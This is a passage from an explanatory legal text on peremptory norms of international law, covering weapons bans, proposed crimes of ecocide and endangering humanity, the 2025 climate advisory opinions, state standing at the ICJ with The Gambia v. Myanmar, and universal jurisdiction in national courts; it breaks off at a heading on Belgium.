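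None of this explains why the list omits the bans on biological and chemical weapons. Few states remain outside the treaties that ban them, and hardly any government openly claims a right to these weapons. A simpler explanation is that the ILC compiled the annex from its own earlier lists, which never included a ban on a particular weapon.

### Is use already covered?

Arguably, the list needs no entry for weapons because it already includes "the basic rules of international humanitarian law". A nuclear or nerve gas attack aimed at a city's population would violate the rule against attacking civilians. It would also be genocide if the attacker intended to destroy a group that the Genocide Convention protects.

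This answer works well for the worst uses, but it does not cover Britain's example of warships at sea, and under the 1996 opinion a state can still argue that its survival is at stake. It also does not address possession. If a weapon can destroy a civilisation, a rule that applies only when someone launches it may come too late, so a minimal enforcer has reason to consider banning some weapons as well as acts.

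The bans on using chemical and biological weapons are probably much closer to being peremptory norms than any nuclear ban is. When investigators blamed Syria's government for sarin attacks, for example, it denied responsibility and did not claim a right to use the gas. The written evidence is stronger for the chemical ban, because only four states are outside its treaty, which expressly forbids use and allows no reservations to its articles. Revulsion at biological weapons may be just as strong, but more states are outside their treaty, and it has no inspectors. Both bans mostly lack the evidence required by the second step of the ILC's test, that states regard the ban as one they could never set aside.

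The case for a peremptory ban on possession is weaker. If a state left the Chemical Weapons Convention and began making nerve gas, other governments would almost certainly condemn it, and the ban on using the gas would still bind it. But to establish that possession was illegal, they would have to show that custom forbids it. If the ban on possession were only ordinary custom, a state that had objected to it from the start could keep its stockpile.

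## Could ecocide or endangering humanity's future be added?

States have no procedure for adding a peremptory norm, so some people who want an absolute ban on wrecking the environment or risking humanity's survival ask states to create a new international crime instead. This wouldn't make the ban peremptory, but it would be some evidence that states accept it. Others ask courts to declare that the ban is already peremptory. Neither approach has yet won support from enough states to establish a peremptory norm.

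### What would count as ecocide

The American biologist Arthur Galston called for a ban on "ecocide" in 1970, in response to American herbicide spraying in Vietnam. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) expressly covers environmental damage only as a war crime, and only in wars between states. Someone who ruins an ecosystem in peacetime commits no crime under the statute unless the conduct amounts to another crime under it, such as a crime against humanity.

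In June 2021 a panel of twelve lawyers drafted a crime to fill this gap. Under the definition in the Stop Ecocide Foundation's *Commentary and Core Text* (2021), ecocide means "unlawful or wanton acts" by someone who knows of a substantial likelihood that they will cause "severe and either widespread or long-term damage to the environment". The panel defined most of the key words:

- "Wanton" means with reckless disregard for damage that would be clearly excessive compared with the expected social and economic benefits.
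- "Severe" damage is very serious harm or disruption to any element of the environment.
- "Widespread" damage goes beyond a limited area, crosses a border, or affects a whole ecosystem, a whole species or many people.
- "Long-term" damage is irreversible, or nature cannot repair it in a reasonable time.

The damage has to be severe and either widespread or long-term. A spill that kills everything in a large lake could qualify even if the lake recovers in a few years, and so could waste that permanently poisons one small valley. The panel chose a midpoint between a 1976 treaty on manipulating the environment as a weapon, for which any one of the three is enough, and a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, which requires all three.

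A prosecutor could show that an act was either "unlawful" or "wanton", and unlawfulness is much easier to prove. Suppose two companies clear rainforest on either side of a border, and both know that it will never grow back. The first country prohibits the clearance, so the executives there commit ecocide whatever the benefits. The second country has licensed it, so a prosecutor must show that the loss was clearly excessive compared with benefits such as jobs and export earnings. An international crime would then depend partly on national law. The commentary that the ICC Assembly of States Parties later circulated defends this on the ground that international law contains few absolute environmental bans. It adds that a national licence cannot excuse what international law forbids.

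The commentary also accepts that housing, transport, energy and food production often cause severe damage while meeting essential needs in the least destructive way available. This concession is sensible, but it makes ecocide unlike torture or genocide, where no court asks whether the benefits were large enough. States could still agree never to set aside a test that weighs benefits against damage, similar to the one in humanitarian law for attacks that harm civilians. But that would be an agreement on how to judge hard cases, which is less than a flat prohibition.

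The mental element has drawn criticism too. By default, the Rome Statute requires the accused to be virtually certain of the consequences. Opinio Juris' *Skeptical Thoughts on the Proposed Crime of “Ecocide” (That Isn’t)* (2021) objects that the panel's "knowledge" standard is closer to recklessness, as the panel acknowledged. This is mostly a complaint about the label, because the statute allows a lower standard for particular crimes. For some ways of misusing a flag of truce or an enemy uniform, for example, it is enough to know that the conduct could cause death or serious injury. A harder problem is that the definition doesn't specify how high a "substantial" likelihood must be. If engineers warn a mining executive of a one-in-ten chance that a waste dam will collapse, a court would have to decide whether that is enough.

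The dam also doesn't need to collapse. The crime is complete once someone commits an act that is likely enough to cause the damage, so under this form of ecocide people can be punished for creating a risk.

### How far the proposal has got

On 9 September 2024 Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa proposed adding the panel's definition to the Rome Statute as a fifth crime. Vanuatu presented the proposal that day to the Assembly's working group on amendments, and in November it presented draft elements of the crime, which guide judges in applying the definition. The group recommended only that it continue its work on all pending proposals.

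Without consensus, adopting the amendment would require 84 votes, two-thirds of the membership as of July 2025. Even after adoption, the court could not try ecocide committed by nationals of a member that had not accepted the amendment, or on that member's territory. Only members would have this protection. If Vanuatu had accepted the amendment and Norway had not, the court could apparently try an American executive for ecocide committed in Vanuatu, but not a Norwegian one. Non-members would probably object, as the United States has objected to ICC cases against its nationals for other crimes.

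Support is growing but is far short of 84 states. The ICCBA, the association of lawyers who practise at the court, lists the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Nigeria, the Republic of Congo and Burundi as later supporters, though Burundi left the court in 2017 and cannot vote. The widest test of support so far was in October 2025 at the World Conservation Congress, a meeting of governments and conservation groups. The campaign's chief executive said in The Brussels Times' *Campaign for recognition of ecocide enters new phase at international court* that 46 states voted on recognising the crime. More voted in favour than abstained, and the few opponents included Norway, Oman, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

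The working group spent most of 2025 on aggression, and by late 2026 American pressure on the court was a more urgent problem for its members. The ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties to be held* (2026) explains that they moved their annual session, which opened on 30 November, from New York to The Hague because of American sanctions on court officials and visa restrictions. Justice in Conflict's *ICC member states must reject US terms to weaken the Court’s jurisdiction* (2026) points to growing signs that members are preparing to change the statute to satisfy Washington. Governments in that position are unlikely to add a crime that could expose foreign oil and mining executives to prosecution. In November 2026 ecocide was still only a proposal, and an alternative had appeared. Mehta (2026), in *Criminalising Catastrophe*, discusses a plan to add "environmental destruction"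 as a twelfth crime against humanity. That would need a smaller change to the statute, but prosecutors would presumably have to prove an attack on civilians. Killean, in *Invited Experts on Ecocide Question*, considers it an advantage of a separate crime that it would avoid requirements of this kind.

National laws have moved faster. Vietnam, Russia and Ukraine have had ecocide in their criminal codes for decades, and Ukraine is applying its provision to damage from the Russian invasion. Belgium's ecocide law came into force on 1 September 2026, and Croatia's government sent a bill to parliament two weeks later, according to Stop Ecocide International's *Breaking News*. The campaign also reports that Mauritius criminalised ecocide in April 2026.

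The European Union's 2024 directive on environmental crime mentions ecocide only in its preamble, as a comparison for the most serious offences. A Council of Europe convention that opened for signature in December 2025 covers intentional acts that cause irreversible, extensive and substantial damage to an ecosystem, but does not use the word "ecocide". It applies only if the damage happens, so it would not cover an executive whose unsafe dam has not yet failed. These laws are evidence that governments condemn the worst environmental destruction, but a state can ban something at home without believing that every state must ban it.

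### A crime of endangering humanity

In a 2017 article, *Endangering Humanity: An International Crime?*, the political theorist Catriona McKinnon proposed a crime she calls postericide, which is intentional or reckless conduct "fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". Conduct is reckless if the person knowingly takes an unacceptable risk, and it can be postericide even if nobody dies. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord similarly recommended exploring an international crime of deliberately or recklessly imposing a risk of human extinction.

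Under existing law, someone who tried to kill everyone on Earth would arguably not be guilty of genocide, because their intent would not be aimed at a particular protected group. A lone attacker might not be guilty of crimes against humanity either, since the Rome Statute requires that these crimes follow or further the policy of a state or organisation.

There are precedents for punishing people before any harm occurs. Most countries punish drunk drivers even if they hit nobody, and the Genocide Convention makes attempts and incitement punishable. McKinnon's proposal has a further justification, which is that if the harm does occur, there may be no court left to try anyone. But attempt and incitement to genocide require intent, whereas postericide would extend to recklessness. Legislators also have data on how often drunk drivers crash, but there is no comparable data on human extinction.

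The first nuclear test, in July 1945, shows how hard such a case could be. Physicists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculated that it would not. According to a 1959 interview by the novelist Pearl Buck, the physicist Arthur Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been higher than about three in a million. With some 2.3 billion people alive, a risk of that size would have meant about 7,000 deaths on average. A court that looked only at the odds would probably acquit someone who took that risk, but one that multiplied the odds by the number of people exposed might convict, unless it thought that ending the war justified the gamble. McKinnon's definition does not settle which approach is right, though a physicist would need to know before deciding whether to proceed.

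Vagueness is therefore a stronger objection to postericide than to ecocide. International criminal law already includes some vague terms, such as "other inhumane acts" in the definition of crimes against humanity, but judges can compare those acts with murder or torture. For postericide, they would have no earlier case of near extinction to use as a comparison. Legislators could reduce the problem by naming specific conduct, such as building a pathogen able to kill most people, but the law would then not cover dangers they had not foreseen.

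Causation is hardest to prove when many people contribute to the harm. In 2019 McKinnon argued that leaders in government and industry who knew the risks of climate change and denied them should be held accountable. But climate change will probably not bring humanity close to extinction, and it is even harder to show that one company's conduct could. The problem is milder for ecocide, but ten thousand landowners who each clear a small plot can still destroy a forest without any of them committing an act likely to destroy it. If the crime is creating a risk, the prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the accused caused actual damage, but must still prove that the accused created enough of the risk.

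Corporations raise a different difficulty, since the ICC can try only natural persons. In a large company, an engineer may know the danger while the director who approves the project has never read the report. The draft elements of ecocide help a little, because a person can be guilty without having weighed the damage against the benefits. But the accused must have known that severe damage was likely, which gives directors a reason to avoid learning about the risks. National courts in many countries can at least fine the company.

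The last objection is that many of the victims do not exist. A policy that reshapes the economy also changes who has children and when, so most people living in a damaged world in 2200 would never have been born without it, and it is hard to say that it made them worse off. If humanity dies out, the later generations never exist at all. Philosophers take this puzzle seriously, but it weakens the case for a crime only to a limited extent. Near extinction would kill billions of people who are alive, and criminal law already punishes offences without an identifiable victim, such as counterfeiting. An earlier proposal for "crimes against future generations", by the legal scholar Sébastien Jodoin and the World Future Council, avoids the puzzle by punishing people who act now, knowing the likely severe consequences for a group's long-term health, safety or survival.

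### Two courts in July 2025

In Advisory Opinion 32/25, adopted in May 2025 and published in July, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that a peremptory norm already prohibits human conduct that may irreversibly damage the ecosystem on which life depends. Chile and Colombia had asked the court, which covers much of Latin America and the Caribbean, what human rights law requires in the climate emergency. Verfassungsblog's *Climate Change and the Environment at the Inter-American Court of Human Rights* (2026) lists the conduct the court meant: large-scale irreversible destruction of primary forests, massive loss of species, persistent pollution of fresh water, the oceans or the air, and irreversible changes to natural cycles such as the carbon cycle.

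Four of the seven judges supported this ruling, which they based on the principle of effectiveness, the idea that courts should read rights so that they achieve their purpose. Their argument was roughly this:

1. International law protects fundamental rights, including the right to life, at its highest rank.
2. Nobody can enjoy these rights without an ecosystem that supports life.
3. If states could agree to allow the irreversible destruction of that ecosystem, the protection of the rights would be worthless.
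4. The ban on destroying it must therefore be peremptory too.

Cerqueira, in *Rethinking Law in Times of Climate Tragedy (Part 3)*, disputes the first step. The International Law Commission (ILC) mostly lists prohibited acts, such as genocide and torture, rather than the rights those acts violate. The fourth step looks weaker still, since it would make almost any precondition of human life peremptory. People also need food and clean water to enjoy their rights, but this does not show that states have accepted a peremptory norm on farming. The court reasoned similarly in 2006, when it called the duty to investigate crimes against humanity peremptory, but Cerqueira notes that its recent judgments have avoided repeating this.

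On 23 July, three weeks after the Inter-American opinion, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) unanimously answered the UN General Assembly's questions about climate change. It held that customary law obliges every state, even one that leaves the climate treaties, to use stringent diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state that subsidises fossil fuels or licenses exploration may therefore be breaking the law. The ICJ also rejected the argument that each country's emissions are too small to matter. According to Just Security's *Climate-Vulnerable States Vindicated in the Hague* (2025), a state seeking reparation must show that climate change caused the damage and that the damage is attributable to a particular state or group of states.

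The ICJ held that these duties are owed to all states (erga omnes). But *The ICJ's Opinion on Climate Change* (Burri, 2025) points out that the court named no new peremptory norm. The court also gave future generations no firm legal position of their own. Its silence on peremptory rank is not a rejection, but several governments had raised the point and the court could have endorsed it.

### Had states accepted the ban?

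The ILC's test depends on what states have accepted, and the Inter-American majority had little evidence of that. It cited environmental treaties, General Assembly resolutions and regional court decisions, which show that states regard environmental protection as important and often as legally required, but not that they think they could never set the ban aside. Nancy Hernández López, the court's president and one of the three judges who did not join this part, thought the duty might be owed erga omnes, as the ICJ later held. Patricia Pérez Goldberg, another of the three, pointed out that in November 2023 the same court had written only of the "progressive recognition" of such a norm. She found it hard to see how states could have reached agreement so soon afterwards.

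The Cambridge law professor Markus Gehring offers the best defence in Columbia Law School's *Jus Cogens and the Climate Crisis*. He concedes that the court did not follow the ILC's method, but argues that courts should read the acceptance requirement more flexibly when human life itself is at stake. He also points to supporting arguments made to the ICJ by states in different parts of the world, including Vanuatu, Panama, Ghana, Burkina Faso and Kiribati.

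Those governments come from several regions, but Gehring names only about ten of the 98 states that took part, and some of them merely raised the possibility. Other states expressly denied that climate norms are peremptory. Burri's team read the participants' submissions and found that only 47 percent said the right to a healthy environment was legally binding, while 24 percent said it was not. That right is broader than a ban on irreversible planetary damage, so the figures are an imperfect guide, but they make it hard to believe that a very large majority of states accepts such a ban as peremptory.

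In a later, more favourable vote in May 2026, the General Assembly backed the ICJ's opinion by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions, allAfrica reported. The opponents included the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia. A majority of that size might satisfy the ILC if it concerned peremptory status, but the opinion these states endorsed did not address it.

Flexibility about acceptance would also reduce the list's authority. If judges can add a norm because humanity needs it, a government can reasonably ask why it should be bound by four judges' view of what humanity needs. Hernández López (2026) herself expects people to contest a regional court's authority to identify norms for the whole world.

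A narrow ban on deliberately destroying the conditions for life would probably be easy for states to accept. No government claims a right to make the planet uninhabitable, and the ILC's 1976 draft listed massive pollution among the gravest wrongs. But such a ban would prohibit almost nothing that anyone now does. The damage the Inter-American Court described comes mostly from farming, logging, mining and burning fuel, which governments license and often subsidise. A norm broad enough to restrict those activities would need the consent of the states that depend on them.

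## Can any state sue another for breaking a peremptory norm?

Any state may sue over violations of some peremptory norms, but only if the accused state has accepted the power of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) to hear that kind of claim. Governments commit many of the worst violations against their own people. The victims cannot sue at the ICJ themselves, and their own government will not, so another state has to. That state needs standing, meaning a legal interest in the claim, which the court has recognized more readily since the 1960s.

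### How uninjured states gained standing

In 1960 Ethiopia and Liberia sued South Africa over its rule in South West Africa, now Namibia. South Africa governed the territory under a League of Nations mandate and had introduced apartheid there. The court accepted jurisdiction in 1962 by 8 votes to 7, but in 1966 the judges split 7 to 7 and the President, Sir Percy Spender, used his casting vote to reject the claims. The court held that Ethiopia and Liberia had no legal interest of their own in how South Africa treated the territory's inhabitants. It added that international law did not recognise an actio popularis, the right of any member of a community to sue in the public interest.

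The court changed direction four years later. Belgium had sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders in Barcelona Traction, a Canadian company, and lost because only Canada could sue on the company's behalf. But the judges distinguished duties owed to one particular state from obligations erga omnes, in which every state has a legal interest. Their examples of obligations erga omnes included the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and racial discrimination.

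Many lawyers read the passage as an apology for the court's 1966 decision. But the passage did not affect the outcome of its own case, and later in that judgment the court held that worldwide human rights treaties did not let a state protect victims who were not its nationals. The court first upheld a claim based on a shared interest in 2012.

Belgium sued Senegal at the International Court of Justice to make it prosecute Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, for torture or extradite him. Habré had lived in Senegal since his overthrow in 1990. None of the alleged victims had been Belgian at the time of the alleged torture, but the court held that all parties to the Convention against Torture share an interest in compliance, so any of them may demand it from another. Lawyers call such duties erga omnes partes, meaning that a state owes them to all the other parties to a treaty, but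 not to states outside it. The court refused to consider Belgium's further claim under customary law because the two governments had no dispute about it when Belgium sued.

When The Gambia accused Myanmar of genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, Myanmar disputed its right to sue. Myanmar argued that The Gambia was a proxy for the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, and that the state with a real interest was Bangladesh, which had taken in most of the refugees. The International Court of Justice rejected both objections in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2022). It held that any party to the Genocide Convention may sue another, even if it has no special interest and the victims are not its nationals. Only the Chinese judge, Xue Hanqin, dissented on standing.

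A good practical argument for this result is that requiring an injured claimant might have left no state able to sue. Bangladesh had attached a reservation to the convention's court clause, so it probably could not have sued without Myanmar's consent.

### Why so many cases are about genocide

A state with standing to sue still needs a court that has jurisdiction. In 2006, the ICJ dismissed the Democratic Republic of the Congo's claims over atrocities that it accused Rwanda of committing on Congolese territory. When Rwanda joined the Genocide Convention, it had made a reservation excluding the court's jurisdiction. The Congo argued that a state could not do this where a peremptory norm was at stake. The court agreed that the ban on genocide is peremptory, but held that this does not create jurisdiction. It treated the reservation as valid because it limited only the court's jurisdiction,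 not Rwanda's duty not to commit genocide. The Congo also invoked other treaties, including the constitution of the World Health Organization, but these did not give the court jurisdiction either.

Governments can accept the ICJ's jurisdiction in general, but fewer than half have done so, many with exceptions. Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council that has. Most other claims must fall under a treaty with a clause that sends disputes to the court. The eight norms on the International Law Commission's list differ greatly in how well such treaties cover them.

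| Norm | Worldwide treaty with a court clause | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Genocide | Genocide Convention, 1948 | Reservations, including those of the United States, China and India |
| Torture | Convention against Torture, 1984 | Negotiation and a request for arbitration must come first; parties can opt out |
| Racial discrimination and apartheid | Racial discrimination convention, 1965 | Negotiation or the treaty's own procedure must come first; some parties have opted out |
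| Slavery | Supplementary slavery convention, 1956 | Negotiation must come first |
| Aggression | None | |
| Crimes against humanity | None | |
| Basic rules of humanitarian law | None | |
| Self-determination | None | |

The genocide clause is the easiest to use because it requires no prior negotiation. Uninjured states have also used the torture clause, as Canada and the Netherlands did when they sued Syria in 2023. But a government that wants the court to rule on a massacre usually has to call it genocide, even if crimes against humanity would be much easier to prove. If it cannot prove intent to destroy a group, the whole claim fails. In 2015 the court found that Serb forces had killed and injured many Croats, but it rejected Croatia's claim because Croatia had not proved genocidal intent, and it had no power to decide whether the killings were some other crime.

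Ukraine could not sue Russia for the 2022 invasion itself, so it recast its claim as a dispute about genocide. It argued that Russia had falsely accused it of genocide and used the accusation as a pretext for war. The International Court of Justice held in February 2024 that invading a country on a false pretext would not violate the Genocide Convention. The court kept only Ukraine's request for a ruling that it had not committed genocide in the east of the country.

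### The Gambia v. Myanmar

In August 2017 Rohingya insurgents attacked police and army posts in Rakhine State, in western Myanmar. The army responded with what it called clearance operations. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, the court accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 dead and found that more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh and that about 392 villages were partly or wholly destroyed.

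The Gambia sued on 11 November 2019. Ten weeks later the court unanimously ordered Myanmar to prevent genocidal acts, restrain its forces and preserve evidence. The court later found, by 11 votes to 4, that Myanmar had breached the order on evidence by burning and destroying the remains of at least five Rohingya villages in May 2020 and building a government base on the site of another in 2021.

Aung San Suu Kyi had led Myanmar's defence, but the army took it over after seizing power in 2021. Eleven states intervened to argue about what the convention means. The main hearings ran from 12 to 29 January 2026, according to *ICJ*, a chronology by the IIMM, the UN body that collects evidence of crimes in Myanmar. The judges heard three witnesses and an expert for The Gambia, and one witness for Myanmar.

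On 19 November 2026 the court held by 9 votes to 6 that Myanmar had committed genocide. It had never before found a state responsible for committing genocide. In 2007 it found only that Serbia had failed to prevent and punish the Srebrenica massacre. The Council on Foreign Relations' *With Genocide Ruling, Justice Finally Descends Upon Myanmar and the Rohingya* (2026) lists the three genocidal acts the court found: killing members of the group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, and imposing measures intended to prevent births. The Gambia had also alleged that Myanmar deliberately imposed living conditions meant to destroy the group, but the court did not find this conclusively proved.

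The judges agreed more widely on other duties. They held by 11 votes to 4 that Myanmar had failed to punish those responsible, and by 14 to 1 that it lacked the laws the convention requires. They also rejected, by 14 to 1, the claim that Myanmar had publicly incited private persons to commit genocide.

### How the court inferred intent

Governments rarely write down a plan to destroy a people, so a claimant usually has to prove genocidal intent from conduct. The court asks whether that intent is the only reasonable inference from the evidence. It also kept its demand for "fully conclusive" evidence, although Judge Hilary Charlesworth had wanted it to reconsider, according to Marko Milanovic's *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Milanovic considers this standard practically the same as proof beyond reasonable doubt.

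Much of the evidence came from two UN bodies. The court treated a fact-finding mission's findings with some caution because the mission had needed only reasonable grounds to believe them, but it considered the mission's methods rigorous. It gave considerable weight to reports by the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), which had applied the criminal standard of proof.

Four groups of factors appear in the International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026):

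- the background, including discriminatory laws, hate speech, earlier military operations and forced displacement
- the selection of Rohingya villages and victims, and the settlement of other groups on the land
- acts against the foundations of the group, namely sexual violence and attacks on children
- the scale of the violence and how systematic it was

The court then considered other explanations for the conduct. Myanmar argued that it was fighting insurgents, and that it could have killed many more Rohingya if it had wanted to destroy them. The judges accepted that the insurgents had attacked, but they found many features of the operations inconsistent with counter-insurgency. They also held that a state can intend to destroy part of a group without taking every opportunity to kill its members. The part at issue was the Rohingya population of northern Rakhine.

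Genocidal intent has to be the only reasonable inference from the evidence, but an army can have that intent while also wanting to defeat insurgents and drive people out. Klamberg (2026) notes in *The Only Reasonable Inference* that the judges agreed on this and disagreed about what the evidence allowed them to infer. The six dissenters did not doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations, but they thought that forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation without any intent to destroy the Rohingya.

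Displacement alone seems a weak explanation, because soldiers attacked people who were already fleeing. Collective punishment is harder to exclude, because an army that wants revenge on a community may also kill children, commit mass rape and burn villages. The majority's best answer is probably that decades of discrimination, the targeting of children and the permanent replacement of the villages together look like more than revenge. But six experienced judges read the same evidence and were not convinced.

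The majority would still have prevailed, by 8 to 5, without the two judges whom the parties appointed for the case. The Gambia's choice, Navi Pillay, voted with the majority. Myanmar's choice, Claus Kreß, the law professor who defends the Nuremberg judgment, voted against it.

In *Gambia v. Myanmar*, Cohen and Shany (2026) object that the court's approach makes it hard to distinguish genocide from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, which may not make the convention more effective. The risk is serious, and gaps in jurisdiction add to it. As long as genocide is the only atrocity crime that states can easily bring before the court, claimants will ask judges to widen its definition. A treaty on crimes against humanity with a similar jurisdiction clause would let the court condemn a massacre without deciding whether the perpetrators meant to destroy the group.

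### Reparation for people who are not the claimant's own

The court ordered Myanmar to investigate those suspected of genocide and to prosecute and punish them where the evidence supports it. Myanmar must also let displaced Rohingya return safely, give back or replace their property, help find the disappeared and provide rehabilitation for the injured. It owes compensation for whatever it cannot fully restore, and has two years to propose that compensation and report on what it has done.

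The court had never before ordered reparation at the request of a state that was not itself injured. The International Law Commission had proposed in 2001 that such a state could claim reparation for the victims, but acknowledged that this partly went beyond existing law. Jane Alice Hofbauer and Philipp Janig, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Reparation for the Rohingya* (2026), describe earlier practice as scarce to non-existent, a point Myanmar stressed. They also note that the court normally presumes a state will not repeat conduct judges have declared unlawful. In this case it ordered guarantees against repetition, citing the continuing exclusion of the Rohingya and Myanmar's persistent denial of harm.

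The Gambia also asked the court to order Myanmar to grant citizenship to all Rohingya. The court refused because this went "beyond the scope" of what was appropriate, and Pillay and the Brazilian judge, Leonardo Brant, criticised the decision. The refusal is understandable, since the court had jurisdiction only under the Genocide Convention, which does not deal with nationality. But it weakens the right to return, because Myanmar has denied citizenship to nearly all Rohingya since 1982, and many refugees will hesitate to go back to a country where they have no secure legal status.

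### The Gaza cases

South Africa sued Israel under the Genocide Convention on 29 December 2023 over its conduct in Gaza. In January 2024 the court ordered Israel to prevent genocidal acts and enable humanitarian aid. In May it ordered Israel to halt its offensive in Rafah, though the judges disagreed about what the wording meant. These orders protect rights while the case continues and do not decide whether Israel has committed genocide, which Israel denies. A judgment is still years away, according to ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026).

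Mark Kersten expects the Myanmar ruling to help South Africa a great deal (*What the ICJ's ruling means for our understanding of genocide*, Justice in Conflict, 2026). A state can no longer answer a charge of genocide merely by showing that it was fighting terrorists or that most of the group survived. This is right, but South Africa still has to rule out every other reasonable explanation for what Israel did.

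Its evidence will also differ. Most of the Rohingya the army killed were already in its power, while most deaths in Gaza came from attacks during the fighting. Milanovic, in EJIL: Talk!, explains that a killing that complies with the law of war can still be a genocidal act, although compliance may be relevant to intent. So the court may have to examine how Israel chose its targets, which mattered much less in Myanmar's case. Some of the judges will probably change too, since a third of the seats come up for election every three years.

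Nicaragua took another route in March 2024 and sued Germany, a major supplier of arms to Israel, for failing to prevent genocide and for helping Israel to violate international law. Both countries have accepted the court's jurisdiction in general, so Nicaragua could add claims about humanitarian law and Palestinian self-determination. In April 2024 the court refused interim measures by 15 votes to 1, but it also refused Germany's request to drop the case. It has not ruled on the merits. A supplier such as Germany may be more likely to obey a judgment than a government at war. But the court may be unable to rule on Nicaragua's claims, because it does not judge states that are not parties to a case, and it might first have to decide whether Israel broke the law.

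### What a judgment achieves

Myanmar's government called the ruling a "great disappointment", according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026), and its spokeswoman stressed that the judges were not unanimous. Full compliance is unlikely because Min Aung Hlaing, who commanded the army in 2017, is now president, so the order to investigate suspects requires his government to investigate him. The government may also be unable to arrange the Rohingya's safe return, because a rebel force, the Arakan Army, captured their main districts in 2024.

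ICJ judgments are binding, but the court cannot enforce them. If a state disobeys, the other party can ask the Security Council to act, but the Council has never ordered measures under this power. The United States blocked Nicaragua's attempt in 1986, after the court ruled against American support for rebels there. The Council scheduled consultations on Myanmar for 25 November 2026 and a private meeting for 7 December. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group said that China and Russia would probably block any enforcement (Lederer, 2026, *Rights groups urge sanctions after top UN court finds Myanmar committed genocide*). The Gambia could turn to the General Assembly, which can only recommend measures.

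Earlier rulings had some effect when the losing government was willing to comply or other states had leverage over it. Senegal agreed to create a court for Habré within weeks of the 2012 judgment, soon after a new president took office. In 2007 the ICJ ordered Serbia to hand over anyone accused of genocide, including the Bosnian Serb general Ratko Mladić. Serbia did not arrest him until 2011, when it badly wanted to join the European Union. Myanmar's rulers currently have no comparable incentive to comply.

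The judgment still gives other governments a reason to act. Britain expelled Myanmar's defence attaché the same day. A state that arms Myanmar can no longer treat the genocide as only an allegation, and another party to the convention could sue it for complicity if its weapons contributed to such crimes. China has excluded the court's jurisdiction under the convention, but Russia has not. The reparation order may also help the Rohingya claim property in a future settlement, although Moffett (2026), in *Repairing a Genocide*, expects the order to be hard to turn into real redress.

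None of this came in time to stop the violence. The judgment came nine years and almost three months after the operations began. No state sued for more than two years. The court then spent two years and eight months on Myanmar's objections and the steps before them, and the rest of the case took another four years and four months. The court issued its interim order much sooner, in January 2020, but most of the killing had ended two years earlier. About 1.2 million Rohingya refugees are still in Bangladesh.

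## Can national courts try atrocity crimes committed anywhere?

Many national courts can, if their country's law allows it and immunity does not protect the suspect. The judgment against Myanmar binds a state and does not send anyone to prison, but in 2025 a court in Argentina issued arrest warrants for Aung San Suu Kyi and 24 other Myanmar officials, according to TRIAL International's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review 2026* (2026). The court relied on universal jurisdiction, a national court's power to try a crime that has no link to its country through where it happened or the nationality of the suspect or victims. A country that is willing to bring such a case and able to get hold of the suspect can enforce the law without a central authority, the consent of the suspect's government or a vote in the Security Council.

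### A power, and sometimes a duty

Universal jurisdiction usually allows a state to prosecute without requiring it to. A state that lets a visiting war criminal go home breaks no rule unless a treaty obliges it to act. The Convention against Torture requires states to prosecute or extradite suspects, though prosecutors can still drop a case if the evidence is weak. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 impose a similar duty for the worst war crimes in wars between states. The Genocide Convention imposes no such duty on third countries.

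National laws also differ on whether the suspect has to be in the country. Since 2002 German prosecutors have been able to take cases with no connection to Germany, its delegate told the UN General Assembly's Sixth (Legal) Committee, but they may decline a case if the suspect is abroad and unlikely to come. Other countries let judges issue warrants for people who have never been there, and a few can hold the whole trial without the accused. In 2024 a Paris court convicted three senior Syrian officials in their absence over the deaths of two French-Syrian citizens. Such a trial preserves evidence and makes travel risky for those convicted, but they stay free and the judges never hear their side.

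### From Eichmann to Koblenz

Israel's trial of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, is the founding precedent for universal jurisdiction over atrocity crimes. Israeli agents kidnapped him in Argentina in 1960, and an Israeli court sentenced him to death the following year. The defence objected that the crimes had happened in Europe before Israel existed. The Genocide Convention was another obstacle, since it provides for trial only where the crime took place or before an international court. Israel's Supreme Court held in 1962 that the convention had not taken away the power to try such crimes, which every state already had under customary law, and that neither the kidnapping nor Eichmann's official position barred the trial. The judges also relied on Israel's connection with the victims, so the judgment does not rest on universal jurisdiction alone.

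The arrest of Augusto Pinochet in London in 1998 showed that even a former head of state could risk prosecution abroad. A Spanish judge wanted him for torture and other crimes in Chile, and in March 1999 the House of Lords held by 6 to 1 that he had no immunity from extradition for torture. Several judges reasoned that the Convention against Torture defines the crime as something officials do, so if immunity covered all official acts, foreign courts could hardly ever try a torturer. But the ruling covered only torture committed after late 1988, by which time Britain, Chile and Spain had all joined the convention, and this removed most of the charges. The British government released Pinochet on health grounds in 2000, and he died in Chile six years later without a conviction.

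The case of Hissène Habré clarified the duty to prosecute. Senegal's courts had refused to try him because parliament had not given them power over torture abroad. In 2012, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ruled for Belgium, holding that neither gaps in national law nor lack of money excused Senegal, which had to prosecute Habré unless it extradited him. The duty covered only torture committed after Senegal joined the Convention against Torture in 1987, although Habré had ruled Chad since 1982 and the ICJ called the ban on torture peremptory. The ban's peremptory status therefore did not itself create a duty to prosecute. Senegal was free to go further, and its special court tried Habré for crimes from his whole time in power.

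An ordinary German court in Koblenz tried two Syrian intelligence officers while the government they had served was still in power. It was the first trial anywhere for torture by the Syrian state. Eyad al-Gharib was sentenced in 2021 to four and a half years for aiding crimes against humanity. Anwar Raslan received a life sentence in January 2022 for crimes that included 27 murders and the torture of at least 4,000 prisoners. But both men had defected and, like many of the witnesses, come to Germany, and the court could not reach officials who had stayed loyal to the Syrian government.

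### Belgium's experiment

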